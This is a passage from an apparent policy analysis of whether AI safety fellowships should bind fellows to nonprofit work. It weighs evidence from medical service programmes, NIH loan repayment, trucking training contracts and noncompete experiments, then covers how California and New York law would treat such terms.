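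The timing of the commitment has a clearer effect. US state programmes that signed up students had significantly lower completion rates than those that signed up qualified health workers. Students' plans change during training; someone who meant to be a family doctor may become interested in a speciality that needs a large hospital. A fellow who signs before trying safety research is in a similar position, which is another reason to attach any obligation to the extension instead of the first twelve weeks.

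### After the obligation ends

Participants tend to leave the place where they served. In the 2009 review, six of the seven studies that compared them with other health workers found participants less likely to stay in the same area, and the seventh found no significant difference. However, 11 of 13 studies found participants more likely than others to work in some underserved area, so many seem to leave their first clinic for another place that is also short of doctors.

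Bärnighausen and Bloom think participants leave partly because they have less choice over their first post. In one study of 183 written accounts by National Health Service Corps clinicians, only 20% described the experience as positive. In surveys of smaller state programmes, between 71% and 90% said they would enrol again. An AI safety charity would probably keep more people in nonprofit work if it let them choose among many employers.

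Later reviews haven't made the evidence much clearer. *A systematic review of strategies to recruit and retain primary care doctors* (2016) covered 11 studies of payments tied to service, six of which had a comparison group. The most striking result came from Japan, where some students receive a free medical education in return for nine years' work in their home region. Afterwards, these doctors were 4.2 times as likely as others to work in rural areas. In West Virginia, by contrast, 14 of 44 doctors (32%) who had received incentives stayed after their obligation, compared with 41 of 108 (38%) who had received none. These groups were so small that the incentives could plausibly have raised retention by 10 percentage points or lowered it by more than 20.

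A more recent review, *General practice workforce retention strategies*, also found mixed results for general practitioners. All three studies with a comparison group were favourable, but the result of one, from Canada, was almost to be expected. It found that doctors whose training had been funded were 3.2 times less likely than others to move away while they still owed service, when moving would have broken their agreement. In the Japanese scheme, participants who went into primary care were more likely than the others to settle in the region. All of them had accepted the same obligation, so the kind of work they wanted to do evidently mattered too.

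The Japanese obligation also lasts nine years, long enough for a doctor to buy a house and put children through school. Even if it did cause doctors to settle, a fellow would form far fewer ties in a year at a safety nonprofit.

### Why the medical studies can't isolate the effect

People choose whether to sign these contracts, and those who already want to work in a poor or rural area have the most reason to sign. A programme can therefore have an excellent record even if it changes very few people's careers.

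Suppose 1,000 students graduate from medical school, and 100 of them have signed a contract to work in an underserved area. Sixty of the 100 would have worked there anyway. The other 40 signed mainly for the money, and 11 of them end up serving. The last two columns of the table show who is still in an underserved area five years after the obligation ends.

| Students who signed | Number | Serve with the contract | Would serve without it | There five years later, with the contract | There five years later, without it |
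|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already wanted to serve | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Signed for the money | 40 | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 60 | 47 | 45 |

The programme can report that 71% of its participants served, exactly the average in the 2009 review. If 20% of the 900 students who didn't sign also work in underserved areas, the contract appears to have raised the rate by 51 percentage points. But most of that gap comes from who signed:

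71 − 20 = (71 − 60) + (60 − 20)

The first bracket is the effect of the contract, 11 points. The second is the selection effect, 40 points.

The long-term comparison is even more misleading. All 17 studies that compared participants with other health workers left out people who took the money but never served. In the example, that excludes 29 of the 100, and 47 of the remaining 71 (66%) are still in underserved areas after five years. If the figure for students who never signed were 15%, the programme would look very successful even though it had added only two doctors.

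Eleven of the 17 studies tried to correct for this by adjusting for differences between the groups, mostly in characteristics such as sex, ethnicity and age, which are poor indicators of what someone wants to do. Only four adjusted for people's earlier intentions or a proxy for them, such as having grown up in an underserved area. Two of the four found that Corps doctors were more likely than others to work in underserved areas, and the other two found that they were less likely to stay where they started. Bärnighausen and Bloom think these four studies are the best evidence that the programmes have a real effect, but they don't consider this proved.

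Studies of the total supply of doctors avoid part of the problem, because a programme that only pays people for what they would have done anyway shouldn't increase the total. One study estimated that abolishing the Corps would reduce the number of doctors in underserved areas by 10% to 11%, but its statistical model of where doctors choose to work may not have removed the selection effect. Two studies of the same programme in northern Ontario reached opposite conclusions. The first found that the number of doctors rose rapidly in the programme's first three years, and the second found that by 1986 the north's supply of doctors had not improved relative to the rest of the province.

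Almost all of this evidence comes from rich countries. The exception in the 2009 review was Friends of Mosvold, a South African scholarship scheme. Its results suggested that such scholarships could recruit staff for rural Africa. It was one of the four programmes without a buyout.

### Evidence on researchers

Bärnighausen and Bloom excluded research posts because people who go into medical research often have different motives from those who treat patients, so NIH's loan repayment programmes are a useful addition. NIH's *Loan Repayment Programs* explains that training costs were pushing some scientists out of research and into better-paid work in industry or private practice, a problem that critics of AI safety fellowships would recognise. The programme for researchers outside NIH now offers up to $100,000 for two years of research at a nonprofit or government institution (NIH, 2026). It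 made 1,444 awards in 2025, worth about $66,000 on average.

The most detailed evaluation is of NIH's separate loan repayment programme for its own staff, who owed two or three years of work at NIH in return. *The NIH Intramural Research Loan Repayment Program* (Glazerman, Silva and Seftor, 2005) compared about 400 recipients with 645 colleagues who had joined the same institutes in the same years with the same job titles. About three quarters of those surveyed responded.

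| Years since joining NIH | Recipients still at NIH | Others still at NIH | Recipients in any research job | Others in any research job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 87% | 99% | 93% |
| 3 | 86% | 69% | 93% | 86% |
| 5 | 53% | 39% | 80% | 77% |
| 8 | 39% | 24% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | 34% | 15% | 74% | 52% |

The contracts account for some of the gap in the first three years, but recipients were also more likely to be at NIH long afterwards. The difference in how many worked in research anywhere was much smaller. By the fifth year it was three percentage points and could have been chance. It widened again after ten years, although that result depends on about 200 people who joined in the programme's early days. The programme seems to have affected where people worked more than whether they did research, which is mildly encouraging for a charity that wants to keep safety researchers outside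 the labs.

There are good reasons to doubt that the programme caused all of this. It can't have attracted the 53% of recipients who hadn't heard of it before they started work at NIH. Some recipients presumably signed up because they already liked the job and expected to stay. Anyone who signed in their second year must also have stayed at least that long, which raises the recipients' early retention figures even if the money had no effect. However, 86% of the comparison group also hadn't heard of the programme when they joined. Many of them may have missed out because they didn't know about it, not because they planned to leave, so the two groups may have been more alike than those in most medical studies.

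After the first contract ended, doctors rather than PhD scientists accounted for the gap in who stayed at NIH. Most recipients had a medical degree and large debts, and doctors can usually earn much more in private practice. AI researchers have similarly lucrative alternatives but may have much less debt.

Drawing on interviews, Glazerman and colleagues report that some recipients stayed at NIH longer than they otherwise might have, while others thought the commitment kept them from the jobs they were training for. Most recipients expected to leave within a year or two of finishing, mainly because NIH had few permanent posts.

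A better comparison would be between people who received an award and people who applied but didn't get one, since both groups wanted it. *Outcomes for NIH Loan Repayment Program Awardees* (Lauer, 2019) makes this comparison for people who applied between 2003 and 2009. But it measures grant applications, grants won and publications, which only indirectly show where people worked.

*Impact of the KL2/Catalyst Medical Research Investigator Training (CMeRIT) Program* used the same kind of comparison for a Harvard award that trains early-career medical researchers and doesn't appear to carry a service obligation. Of the 109 winners, 92% stayed in clinical and translational research, the kind that turns laboratory findings into treatments, compared with 75% of the unsuccessful applicants for whom there was reliable information. Winners may have been stronger candidates to begin with, so the award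 probably caused less than the full 17-point difference.

The 75% figure suggests how many people will stay in a field without an award or an obligation. The share of MATS alumni who work on AI safety is also 75%, so an obligation that fellows could meet by doing safety research at a lab might affect at most the remaining quarter.

Knowing a researcher's employer is also not always enough to judge their independence. According to The Scientist, an investigation by the journal *Science* found that more than a third of nearly 200 clinical scientists in the loan repayment programme had broken its rules by accepting money for consulting or industry work, many perhaps without realising it. A fellow could likewise spend two years at a university while consulting for a lab.

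### Adding a contract to free training

The medical and NIH programmes combine money with an obligation, and most studies compare their participants with people who had neither. AI safety charities already pay for training, so they need to know the effect of adding an obligation while keeping the money the same. A large US trucking company made almost exactly that change.

The company gave new drivers two to three weeks of training for a commercial licence. At first the training was free and drivers could leave at any time. The company then introduced a contract that charged drivers $3,500 to $4,000 if they left within 12 months. Several years later it moved to an 18-month contract, with a penalty that started at about $5,000 and fell by roughly $65 a week. Pay didn't change with either contract.

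In *Training Contracts, Employee Turnover, and the Returns from Firm-Sponsored General Training*, Hoffman and Burks (2017) could measure the effect on quitting because the company's training schools adopted the first contract at different times. Some state governments took longer than others to approve it. Three schools began using it in early spring 2002 and a fourth that autumn, while a fifth never did. Hoffman and Burks could therefore compare changes in quitting at schools that had adopted a contract with changes at schools that hadn't yet. Drivers had little opportunity to avoid the contract by picking another school, because 93% went to the one that most drivers from their state attended.

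Both contracts reduced quitting by about 15%. When Hoffman and Burks allowed for separate trends at each school, the estimates rose to about 20%. New recruits were about as productive as before, so the penalty probably changed how drivers behaved after they joined.

The contracts reduced quitting partly by delaying it. Under the 12-month contract, quitting fell most in the second half of the year, then rose in the three months after the penalty expired. But drivers hired under either contract were still slightly less likely to quit in any given week after two years, so delay doesn't explain the whole effect.

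The 18-month contract reduced quitting most in its last six months, when little of the penalty was left. This is surprising because the penalty shrank every week, so it should have deterred drivers most at the beginning. Drivers may have treated 18 months as a target or felt that they owed it to the company to finish, and some may not have understood that the penalty was falling. If a sense of duty was part of the reason, a written promise could influence fellows even if the sum behind it were small.

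Hoffman and Burks also built a model of drivers' decisions to estimate what the contracts were worth to each side. They fitted it to data from 699 drivers on the 12-month contract, then simulated all three arrangements. "Welfare" in the table is a dollar value for a driver's earnings, how much the driver likes the job, and opportunities elsewhere.

| Simulated result | No contract | 12-month contract | 18-month contract |
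|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers remaining after 40 weeks | 41% | 56% | 53% |
| Drivers remaining after 60 weeks | 30% | 43% | 40% |
| Company's profit per driver | $3,123 | $4,907 | $5,210 |
| Welfare per driver | $57,933 | $54,840 | $54,231 |

With the 12-month contract, the company gained about $1,800 per driver. The driver lost about $3,100, or 5% of welfare, mostly from being less free to leave a job that had turned out badly. Hoffman and Burks are less confident in the combined net loss, which depends more heavily on the model's assumptions. They also point out that companies might train fewer people without such contracts. That argument for contracts is weaker for a charity that already trains people without one.

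### What carries over to AI safety fellows

The trucking result shows that even two or three weeks of training can support a year-long obligation that changes what people do. If drivers earned around 30 cents a mile and covered about 2,000 miles a week, the $3,750 penalty was only about six weeks' pay. A buyout equal to the cost of a twelve-week fellowship would be about as large relative to a lab salary. The trucking company collected only about 30% of what leavers owed.

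But the drivers had much less money and worse alternatives than AI safety fellows have. Among drivers whose credit scores the researchers could see, the median was 564, compared with 723 for the US population, so many would have struggled to borrow $3,750. Among former drivers who answered a survey, 48% had taken a job outside trucking or become unemployed, and only 12% had moved to another long-haul job. A fellow who leaves a nonprofit for Anthropic gets a much higher salary in the same field, and Anthropic can pay the penalty.

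Economic theory gives a reason to expect a weaker effect in that situation. If everyone can bargain freely, a penalty for leaving should change who pays whom but not who works where, because the employer that values the worker most will buy out the contract. The trucking company couldn't negotiate with each of its thousands of drivers, but a lab can easily negotiate with a researcher it is hiring. Hoffman and Burks suggest that training contracts may have less effect on highly skilled workers for this reason.

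The NIH results probably exaggerate what a fellowship could achieve, because the payments were so large relative to salaries. The staff programme paid up to $35,000 a year, and 61% of recipients had started on less than $50,000, so the maximum was worth at least 70% of starting salary for most of them. The same proportion for a nonprofit researcher earning $200,000 would be $140,000 a year, which would nearly close the gap with a lab offering $350,000. A fellowship that ended before the job began would add nothing to the researcher's nonprofit salary.

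The trucking figures still allow a rough guess at the size of the effect. Suppose 30 of every 100 fellows would otherwise join a lab within a year. If an obligation reduced that number by 15%, as the trucking contracts reduced quitting, four or five more fellows would stay out of the labs that year. In the simulation, the 12-month contract cut the share of drivers who left within 40 weeks from 59% to 44%, or by about a quarter, which would correspond to seven or eight fellows. Some of these fellows would join a lab as soon as the year was over. Given the labs' salaries, four or five seems more likely unless the buyout is very expensive.

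A charity could test whether obligations change where people work by introducing one for some cohorts and not others. Bärnighausen and Bloom suggest a similar trial in which medical schools or graduating years receive different offers, although they doubt it would be practical. With three MATS cohorts of 120 a year, and three quarters of fellows taking the extension, about 270 people a year could take part. If an obligation cut the share joining labs from 30% to 15%, a trial with one year's fellows would have a good chance of detecting the change, once enough time had passed to see where they went. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 2,500 fellows, or more than nine years of recruitment.

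## Whether obligations drive away good applicants

A trial among fellows who have accepted an obligation can't show how many people read the terms and didn't apply. Supporters of obligations expect that most of those people would have joined a lab anyway, while opponents expect that they include many of the best researchers.

The supporters' prediction comes from an old idea in labour economics. Employers who pay for training lose money on workers who soon leave, but they can't easily identify them at an interview. *Self-Selection and Turnover in the Labor Market* (Salop and Salop, 1976) showed that workers could sort themselves if a company paid less at first and more later. People who expect to leave early would look elsewhere, because they would get the low pay and miss the high pay.

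An obligation could sort fellows in the same way. Suppose a fellowship is worth B more to an applicant than their next best option. The penalty for joining a lab early is F, and p is the applicant's own estimate of the chance that they will end up paying it. An applicant who cares only about the expected cost should accept if

pF < B

If a training program is worth $20,000 to applicants and they would owe a $90,000 penalty for later joining a frontier lab, they will accept a place when they think their chance of owing it is below about 22%. The penalty therefore deters people who plan to join OpenAI, but not people set on nonprofit work.

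However, p depends on both the applicant's chance of getting an offer from a lab and their chance of accepting it. A strong researcher with an 80% chance of an offer and a 20% chance of accepting it has a p of 16%. A weak researcher with a 20% chance of an offer and an 80% chance of accepting it has the same p, and both would sign. An undecided strong researcher, with an 80% chance of an offer and a 50% chance of accepting it, has a p of 40% and would not sign. Strong applicants also tend to have better alternatives, so B is smaller for them. The clause can therefore select for commitment but against ability, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

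A buyout that labs are willing to pay weakens both effects. Applicants who expect a future employer to cover F have little reason to avoid the programme.

### A restrictive clause in 14,000 job offers

The best evidence on who turns down a restrictive contract comes from finance. For *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with an investment firm that sent about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. The job was to screen eight CVs for up to an hour's pay, with a chance of further work. Some contracts contained a noncompete clause that barred the recruiter from working for competitors for six months.

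Cowgill and colleagues assigned the terms at random. One group's contract had no noncompete. A second group's contract had it on page seven of eight, where the firm had previously put it. For a third group, the firm mentioned the clause in its first message, put it on page one and required a separate signature. They also randomly set the offered wage at either $25 or $60 an hour.

The visible clause cut the number of people who signed by 15%. It reduced the number who finished the task by as much as a pay cut of about $12 an hour would have. It deterred women more than men, and recruiters who normally charged high rates more than those who charged low ones. An asking rate is only a rough sign of quality, but opponents of obligations would predict the larger effect on high-rate recruiters.

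The people who signed the visible clause weren't especially committed to keeping it, either. A second firm later offered work to everyone who had signed with the first. After the first firm reminded its former workers of their obligations, the hidden clause reduced moves to the second firm by 52% and the visible one by 36%. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that the visible clause may have attracted people who thought nobody would catch them breaking it.

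The hidden clause had a much weaker effect on recruitment, mainly because few people saw it. Half of those who opened that version of the contract spent 2.6 seconds or less on the page. A charity could probably protect its application numbers by hiding an obligation in the small print, but fellows who discovered it a year later would have good reason to feel cheated and would warn others.

A fellowship's obligation should be less off-putting than this job's noncompete, which lasted six months in return for an hour's work and covered finance, technology, healthcare and several other industries across the whole United States. Freelancers also depend on having several clients. More importantly, a noncompete gives nobody a reason to become a recruiter, but some safety researchers want to work outside the labs and might prefer a programme full of people who agree with them. We can't tell from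 the experiment how many such researchers there are.

### Applicants who can't predict their own careers

Self-selection works only if people have some idea of what they will do. The truck drivers whose training contracts Hoffman and Burks studied apparently didn't. Managers had to discuss the contract at interview, so recruits should have known about it, yet it made almost no difference to who joined. Recruits under the contract were about as productive as earlier ones and had similar backgrounds, and it isn't clear that the company fired fewer of them. Hoffman and Burks think newcomers couldn't tell how good they would be at long-haul driving because it is very different from most other jobs.

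Many fellows are in a similar position. A physicist who has never done alignment research can't easily judge whether a lab will want to hire them, or whether they will want to go. If such people all guess roughly the same probability p of joining a lab, an obligation won't separate the committed from the rest. It may just put off cautious people, who dislike giving up options they might later want.

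If the obligation applied only to the extension, fellows would be better able to judge whether to accept it. Those with lab offers could decline the extension and leave with twelve weeks of free training, but those who signed would be less likely to regret it.

### Two versions of the same aid at NYU

The way a funder words an obligation can matter even when the money is identical. Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, studied an experiment at New York University's law school, which wanted more of its graduates to go into public-interest law, a field that usually pays much less than corporate law. The school offered some admitted applicants one of two aid packages, assigned by lottery.

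| | Loan package | Tuition package |
|---|---|---|
| During law school | The student takes on a loan | The school covers tuition |
| Afterwards, in public-interest law | The school pays off the loan | The student owes nothing |
| Afterwards, in another job | The student repays the loan | The student reimburses the school |

The two packages were worth the same amount. Under either, a student who chose public-interest law got the same help, and one who chose a corporate firm had to pay. The main difference was that students with the loan package were in debt from the start, whereas those with the tuition package owed money only if they took a job outside public-interest law.

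When the school announced the lottery results before students decided whether to enrol, those offered the tuition package were about twice as likely to enrol. Recipients of the tuition package were also more likely to take a first job in public-interest law, by roughly a third or more. Field's explanation is that people dislike being in debt, even when they can expect someone else to pay it off.

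Debt may also push people towards better-paid work. *Constrained After College* examined a highly selective university that replaced the loans in its financial aid with grants in the early 2000s. Debt led graduates to choose substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public-interest jobs. A fellowship loan that the charity promised to cancel after a year of service could therefore work against its purpose by making a lab salary feel more necessary.

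A charity could avoid much of this by calling the money a grant. "We will pay your stipend, and you repay it if you join a lab within a year" should attract more people than "we will lend you your stipend and cancel the loan after a year elsewhere", though the sums are the same. Field's results suggest that the grant version might also keep more fellows out of the labs. But both NYU packages carried a condition, so the experiment doesn't show how many more students would have enrolled without one. A charity whose fellowships are now unconditional needs that comparison most.

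### Who accepts an obligation when they have a choice

US doctors can choose between a strict service programme, the National Health Service Corps, and a loose one, Public Service Loan Forgiveness. The loose one covers many occupations and cancels the rest of a borrower's federal student loans after 120 monthly payments made while working for a qualifying employer. About 68% of health system employers qualify, so a well-paid specialist at a city hospital can take part.

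*Impact of Service-Based Student Loan Repayment Program on the Primary Care Workforce* (Davis, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 10,677 family doctors about three years after they finished training. Between 2016 and 2020, the share using the loose programme rose from 7% to 22%, while the Corps's share stayed at 4% to 5%. But 82% of the doctors with Corps support worked in medically underserved settings, against 24% of those in the loose programme and about 20% of all the doctors surveyed.

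Some of the Corps's low share is due to its limited budget. *Medical student intentions to practice internal medicine in underserved areas* also suggests that its complicated, narrow eligibility rules deter students who would otherwise be interested. Even so, a charity faces a similar choice in deciding which work counts. If it counted safety work at any employer, including a lab, it would probably lose few applicants but also change few careers.

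Debt strongly affects who wants the loose programme. Davis and colleagues report from earlier data that 48% of recent medical graduates in the most indebted third planned to use it, compared with 16% in the least indebted third. Interest in the Corps and similar federal programmes was 2% to 3% regardless of debt. *Role of Debt and Loan Forgiveness/Repayment Programs in Osteopathic Medical Graduates’ Plans* also found that graduates with high debt were more likely to use forgiveness or repayment programmes. In a 1999 survey of 468 US generalist doctors, a quarter had received support with a service obligation, and *Medical training debt and service commitments* (2000) concluded that the high cost of training had encouraged people to accept such support. AI researchers with funded PhDs face much less of this financial pressure.

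Students' willingness to accept an obligation depends on their other options as well as on debt. Goto and Kakihara (2016), in *A discrete choice experiment studying students' preferences for scholarships*, asked 347 Japanese students preparing for medical school entrance exams whether they would accept various hypothetical scholarships to private schools, which cost about nine times as much as public ones. The strictest scholarship required nine years' work in a specified speciality in a rural region. Among students who had planned to apply only to public schools, 78% would accept it if it covered all their tuition. Among those already considering private schools, who were more likely to have a parent with a medical practice, 36% would.

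The survey also allows a rough estimate of the tuition discount that would offset each extra year of obligation. Dividing the estimated effect of a year by the effect of tuition gives about $1,500 off annual tuition for students who had ruled out private schools, or about $9,000 over a six-year degree. Students who hadn't ruled them out, and so had more options, wanted about three times as much, or about $4,600 a year and $28,000 over the degree.

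Students objected much more to having their speciality chosen for them than to working in a rural area, which had no clear effect on their answers. Goto and Kakihara suspect that some students didn't know what rural work would involve. If researchers react similarly, an obligation that limits their choice of employer but not their research topic may put off fewer of them. It would still tend to attract people without savings or a competing offer. A lack of savings is weak evidence about someone's ability as a researcher, though a lack of other offers may be stronger evidence.

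### Losing a tenth of MATS's applicants

MATS had about 2,200 applicants for 120 places in summer 2026, so it could lose some and still fill every place. The effect would depend on which applicants it lost.

Suppose a service obligation deters 220 people, a tenth of the total. The table compares three ways this could happen. It assumes that MATS ranks applicants correctly, that everyone offered a place accepts and that ability follows a normal distribution. The last column shows how far the average fellow is above the average applicant, in standard deviations.

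| Who stays away | Lost from the original 120 | Ranks MATS admits from | Average fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1–120 | 2.03 |
| A tenth, at random | 12 | 1–133 | 1.98 |
| 40% of the top 300, and 5% of the rest | 48 | 1–200 | 1.80 |
| The 220 strongest | 120 | 221–340 | 1.14 |

Random deterrence hardly matters, because MATS replaces the 12 good people it loses with 12 who are almost as good. When the losses are concentrated in the top 300, the average falls nearly five times as far, even though the number of applicants is the same. The last row is a worst case, since it is very unlikely that all of the strongest applicants would refuse.

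MATS can't really rank 2,200 people this precisely. If its scores are only loosely related to research ability, all the gaps between the rows shrink. But if a few exceptional researchers produce most of the useful results, an average understates the damage from losing them.

The benefits are also uncertain. If 36 of the 120 fellows would otherwise join a lab within a year, an obligation as effective as the trucking contracts would keep about five of them from doing so. That could easily justify replacing 12 fellows with near-equals, but it would not justify losing 48 of the best.

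That judgement changes if most of the 48 would have gone to labs. Suppose they include all 36 lab-bound fellows. A funder that does not value safety work at labs would have lost only 12 people it wanted, and it would have 48 places for others. The Future of Life Institute, whose donation clause covers lab safety teams, might consider this a success. A funder that values that work would have lost 48 of its best fellows.

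### Where deterred applicants would go

A researcher put off by a service obligation can still join a lab. Anthropic's own fellowship pays more than twice as much a week as MATS and leaves fellows free to work elsewhere afterwards. If MATS imposed an obligation, an undecided applicant with offers from both would have one more reason to choose Anthropic. They would then train inside the company's network, and MATS would lose the chance to introduce them to METR or Redwood Research.

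Most of the evidence on obligations understates this problem because it comes from people with less choice. Goto and Kakihara told students to imagine that only one private school had accepted them, so refusing could mean another year of exam preparation. They acknowledge that students with a second offer might have answered differently. Students admitted to NYU could presumably go to other law schools, and changing the form of the aid was enough to double enrolment.

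If all the charitable programmes adopted the same obligation, applicants couldn't avoid it by choosing another charity, but they could still apply to the labs' fellowships, where the strongest would have the best chance of getting in. Charities might keep more of these applicants by paying more, although matching the labs would be expensive. They could also offer things the labs' programmes don't, such as a wide choice of independent mentors.

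### What a programme could measure

With little extra work, MATS could measure how much a service obligation deters good applicants. It already scores applicants before the last stage, which about 600 people reached in summer 2026, so it could tell a random half of these finalists that an offer would include an obligation. Comparing the two halves would show how many people dropped out because of the obligation and how strong they had looked beforehand. Announcing the obligation publicly would be less informative, because MATS would never learn who had decided not to apply.

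If 90% of finalists normally continued and the obligation cut this to 80%, data from a single cohort would very likely show the difference. It would take longer to find out whether the strongest applicants were more likely to leave. If the obligation put off 15% of finalists in the stronger half and 5% in the weaker half, one cohort would probably be too small to show the difference, but three cohorts, or about a year's recruitment, would probably be enough.

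MATS could also offer some finalists an extra $5,000 or $10,000 with the obligation, to estimate how much it would have to pay to keep its applicants. Cowgill and colleagues randomised pay as well as their clause, so they could express the clause's effect as an hourly wage.

Another lottery could separate an obligation's effect on who joins MATS from its effect on what fellows do afterwards. MATS would ask one group of fellows to accept an obligation, then release half of them at random when the fellowship ended. Both halves would have signed the same terms, so any difference in how many joined labs would come from the obligation. MATS could also compare the released fellows with a group that never had an obligation. Both groups would be free to join a lab, so any difference would mostly reflect who had been willing to sign. Cowgill and colleagues used a similar lottery to release some recruiters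 from their noncompetes early, and those recruiters were 20% more likely to apply for a job with a competitor.

With only 120 fellows in a cohort, this second lottery would take years to produce a clear result. Meanwhile, MATS could ask everyone who turned down an obligation where they went instead. If most had joined Anthropic's or OpenAI's fellowship, the obligation would be helping the labs recruit.

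## Whether the terms can be enforced

Courts in California and England will not order people to perform personal services, even when they have clearly promised to. If a fellow leaves METR for OpenAI halfway through an agreed year, METR can usually recover only money. The strength of a service obligation therefore depends on the payment owed for leaving early. Whether a court would order that payment depends mostly on how the contract sets the amount and what makes it fall due.

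### A government's debt and a charity's claim

Governments can write their own collection rules. CyberCorps pays for cybersecurity degrees in return for an equal period of government work. If a graduate doesn't serve, rules in the Federal Register (2023) turn the unpaid award into a federal student loan, with interest running from the date of the award. Graduates have 18 months to show that they have started a qualifying job and five years to finish their service. They must document their employment every year and may have to repay the award if they don't. The university calculates the debt and tries to collect it, and the Treasury can pursue what remains. The government doesn't have to prove what it lost, because the debt is fixed by statute, as it is for the National Health Service Corps.

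A charity has to sue to recover its training costs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that even the City of Oakland could pursue a police officer's training costs only "as an ordinary creditor", according to the law firm KMTG. An ordinary creditor must prove the contract and the breach, win a judgment and then collect it. But the debt might survive a fellow's bankruptcy, because US bankruptcy law makes it hard to escape an obligation to repay a scholarship or stipend.

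Lawsuits over training costs can be slow and expensive. Los Angeles sued a former police officer for $34,000 in August 2001, went on to pursue 43 officers, and lost on appeal in 2015. A steel company, USS-POSCO, won $28,000 from an electrician and asked for $166,798.50 in legal fees. It said it had fought hard partly because he tried to bring a class action. The trial judge awarded $80,000, but the appeal court sent the fee award back for reconsideration. A charity's contract could let it recover its legal fees, but California makes such clauses apply to both sides, so the charity might have to pay the fellow's legal fees if it lost.

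### Repaying training costs in California

Many fellowships run in California, whose law is unusually strict on contracts that limit where people work. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the California Supreme Court refused to add an exception for narrow or reasonable noncompetes. Since 2024 the state has also treated contracts that break this rule as unenforceable wherever people signed them. A fellow who trained in London and moved to a lab in San Francisco could try to rely on the 2024 change.

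In California, a promise to repay training costs is more likely to be enforceable than a flat promise not to work at a frontier lab, which would probably fail. In *City of Oakland v. Hassey* (2008), a police recruit had agreed to repay $8,000 for his academy training if he left within five years, with a fifth forgiven for each year he stayed. He resigned three months after graduating, when a supervisor suggested that he leave before the department dismissed him. The California Court of Appeal upheld the debt because he remained free to join another police force or work anywhere else, but it also ruled that Oakland had broken the law by keeping his last pay cheque.

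Floyd Case, an electrician at a steel company, joined a voluntary three-year training programme. He agreed to repay $30,000 if he left on completing it, less $1,000 for each month he stayed afterwards. Two months after finishing, he left for a job at a national laboratory. In *USS-POSCO Indus. v. Case* (2016), the California Court of Appeal found no restraint of trade. Case could have qualified as an electrician without the programme, his new skills were useful to other employers, and he saw the terms in advance, on a single page. The debt was also well below the company's estimate of its costs, which was $46,000 per trainee at the outset and over $60,000 later.

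The judges distinguished Case's contract from two that the California Supreme Court had struck down. In 1916 the court refused to enforce a contract requiring payment of $5,000 for joining a competing business, and in 1965 it refused to let a company cancel a former employee's pension because he worked for a competitor. On this view, an employer may require employees to repay the cost of training but may not penalize them for working for a competitor.

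The Los Angeles police contract fell somewhere between the two. Officers who left within five years had to repay their training costs only if they joined another police force within a year of leaving. Those terms are very close to those of a fellowship that charges only people who join labs. In *In re Acknowledgment Cases* (2015), the California Court of Appeal voided the contract because California employers must pay for training that they require for their own purposes. The academy taught 644 hours of material that every officer in the state needs and 420 hours that only Los Angeles required. The city had no evidence of how the cost was split between the two, so it recovered nothing. The court didn't decide whether charging only those who joined another force restrained them from working, and that question remains open for training costs.

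All three cases involved employers. MATS fellows aren't employees, so the rule about required training shouldn't apply to them, but a court could treat them as employees anyway. A twelve-week programme with a mentor resembles a course, but a year spent writing papers on a mentor's project for a monthly stipend looks more like a job. If a judge decided it was a job, reclaiming the stipend could amount to reclaiming wages, which California forbids. Oakland's $8,000 didn't include the recruit's pay, and the steel company claimed only $28,000 in training costs, although it put its total investment in Case at about $150,000 including wages and benefits.

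### The ban on stay-or-pay contracts

From 1 January 2027, California will ban most stay-or-pay contracts, under which workers owe money if they leave a job early. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) originally applied the ban to contracts made from January 2026. An amendment signed by the governor on 30 September 2026 postponed the ban by a year and suspended the original version for 2026 (GovBuddy, *AB 1697*, 2026). Rosenquist (2026) points out in *California's TRAP Reset* that workers may still challenge 2026 contracts on other grounds, and asks what happens if the parties sign a contract in 2026 and amend it in 2027. A charity that signs a fellowship agreement in 2026 and extends it in 2027 could face that question.

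The ban appears at first to cover fellowships. It defines a "worker" to include anyone in a job or skills training programme, and a "training provider" needn't be connected with an employer. A "debt" includes education costs, even if the person took on the debt voluntarily and may never have to pay it.

The prohibition is narrower than these definitions because it covers only employment contracts and contracts that people must sign as a condition of employment or a "work relationship". A fellowship might not count as a work relationship, since the definition of a worker lists training programmes separately. But a judge might reply that defining trainees as workers would have little point if the prohibition didn't protect them.

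The prohibition also covers only payments that fall due when someone's work "with a specific employer terminates", so small changes in a contract could determine whether a payment is prohibited.

| The fellow must repay after | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| Leaving METR within a year, under a contract METR required | Very probably |
| Dropping out of the fellowship | Possibly, if the fellowship is a work relationship |
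| Doing less than a year's work at any qualifying nonprofits | Probably not, because changing employers costs nothing |
| Taking a job at a lab | Probably not, because the payment depends on starting a job |

The last two answers are untested. A fellow who leaves METR for OpenAI could argue that the contract penalises both leaving one job and starting another.

The exceptions would be little help to a private charity. One protects loan repayment and forgiveness programmes run by governments. Another allows employers to reclaim the cost of a degree from an accredited institution, if the contract is separate from the job and the debt shrinks in proportion to the time served. MATS doesn't award degrees, so it wouldn't qualify. A charity that funds a PhD is closer to qualifying, but the exception covers tuition rather than living costs and assumes that an employer paid.

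If the ban did apply, workers could sue on behalf of others in the same position and recover their losses or $5,000 each, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. For the 270 or so MATS fellows who might take an extension each year, the minimum would be $1.35 million.

### New York and England

New York's Trapped at Work Act initially threatened fellowships more than California's law did. As passed in December 2025, it protected interns, volunteers and independent contractors as well as employees. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) restricted it to employees who owe money to their employer or to the employer's agent or assignee. The Act no longer appears to cover a charity that gives a grant to someone it doesn't employ, unless the charity is collecting on an employer's behalf.

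Lawyers disagree about when New York's amended Trapped at Work Act takes effect. *New York Enacts Chapter Amendment to “Trapped at Work Act”* (Paglialonga and Piccigallo, 2026) gives the date as 19 December 2026, while the law firm Jackson Lewis (2026) gives 13 February 2027. An analysis on Mondaq treats both dates as possible. The Act itself gives employees no right to sue, but the state can fine an employer $1,000 to $5,000 for each person it asks to sign a banned agreement.

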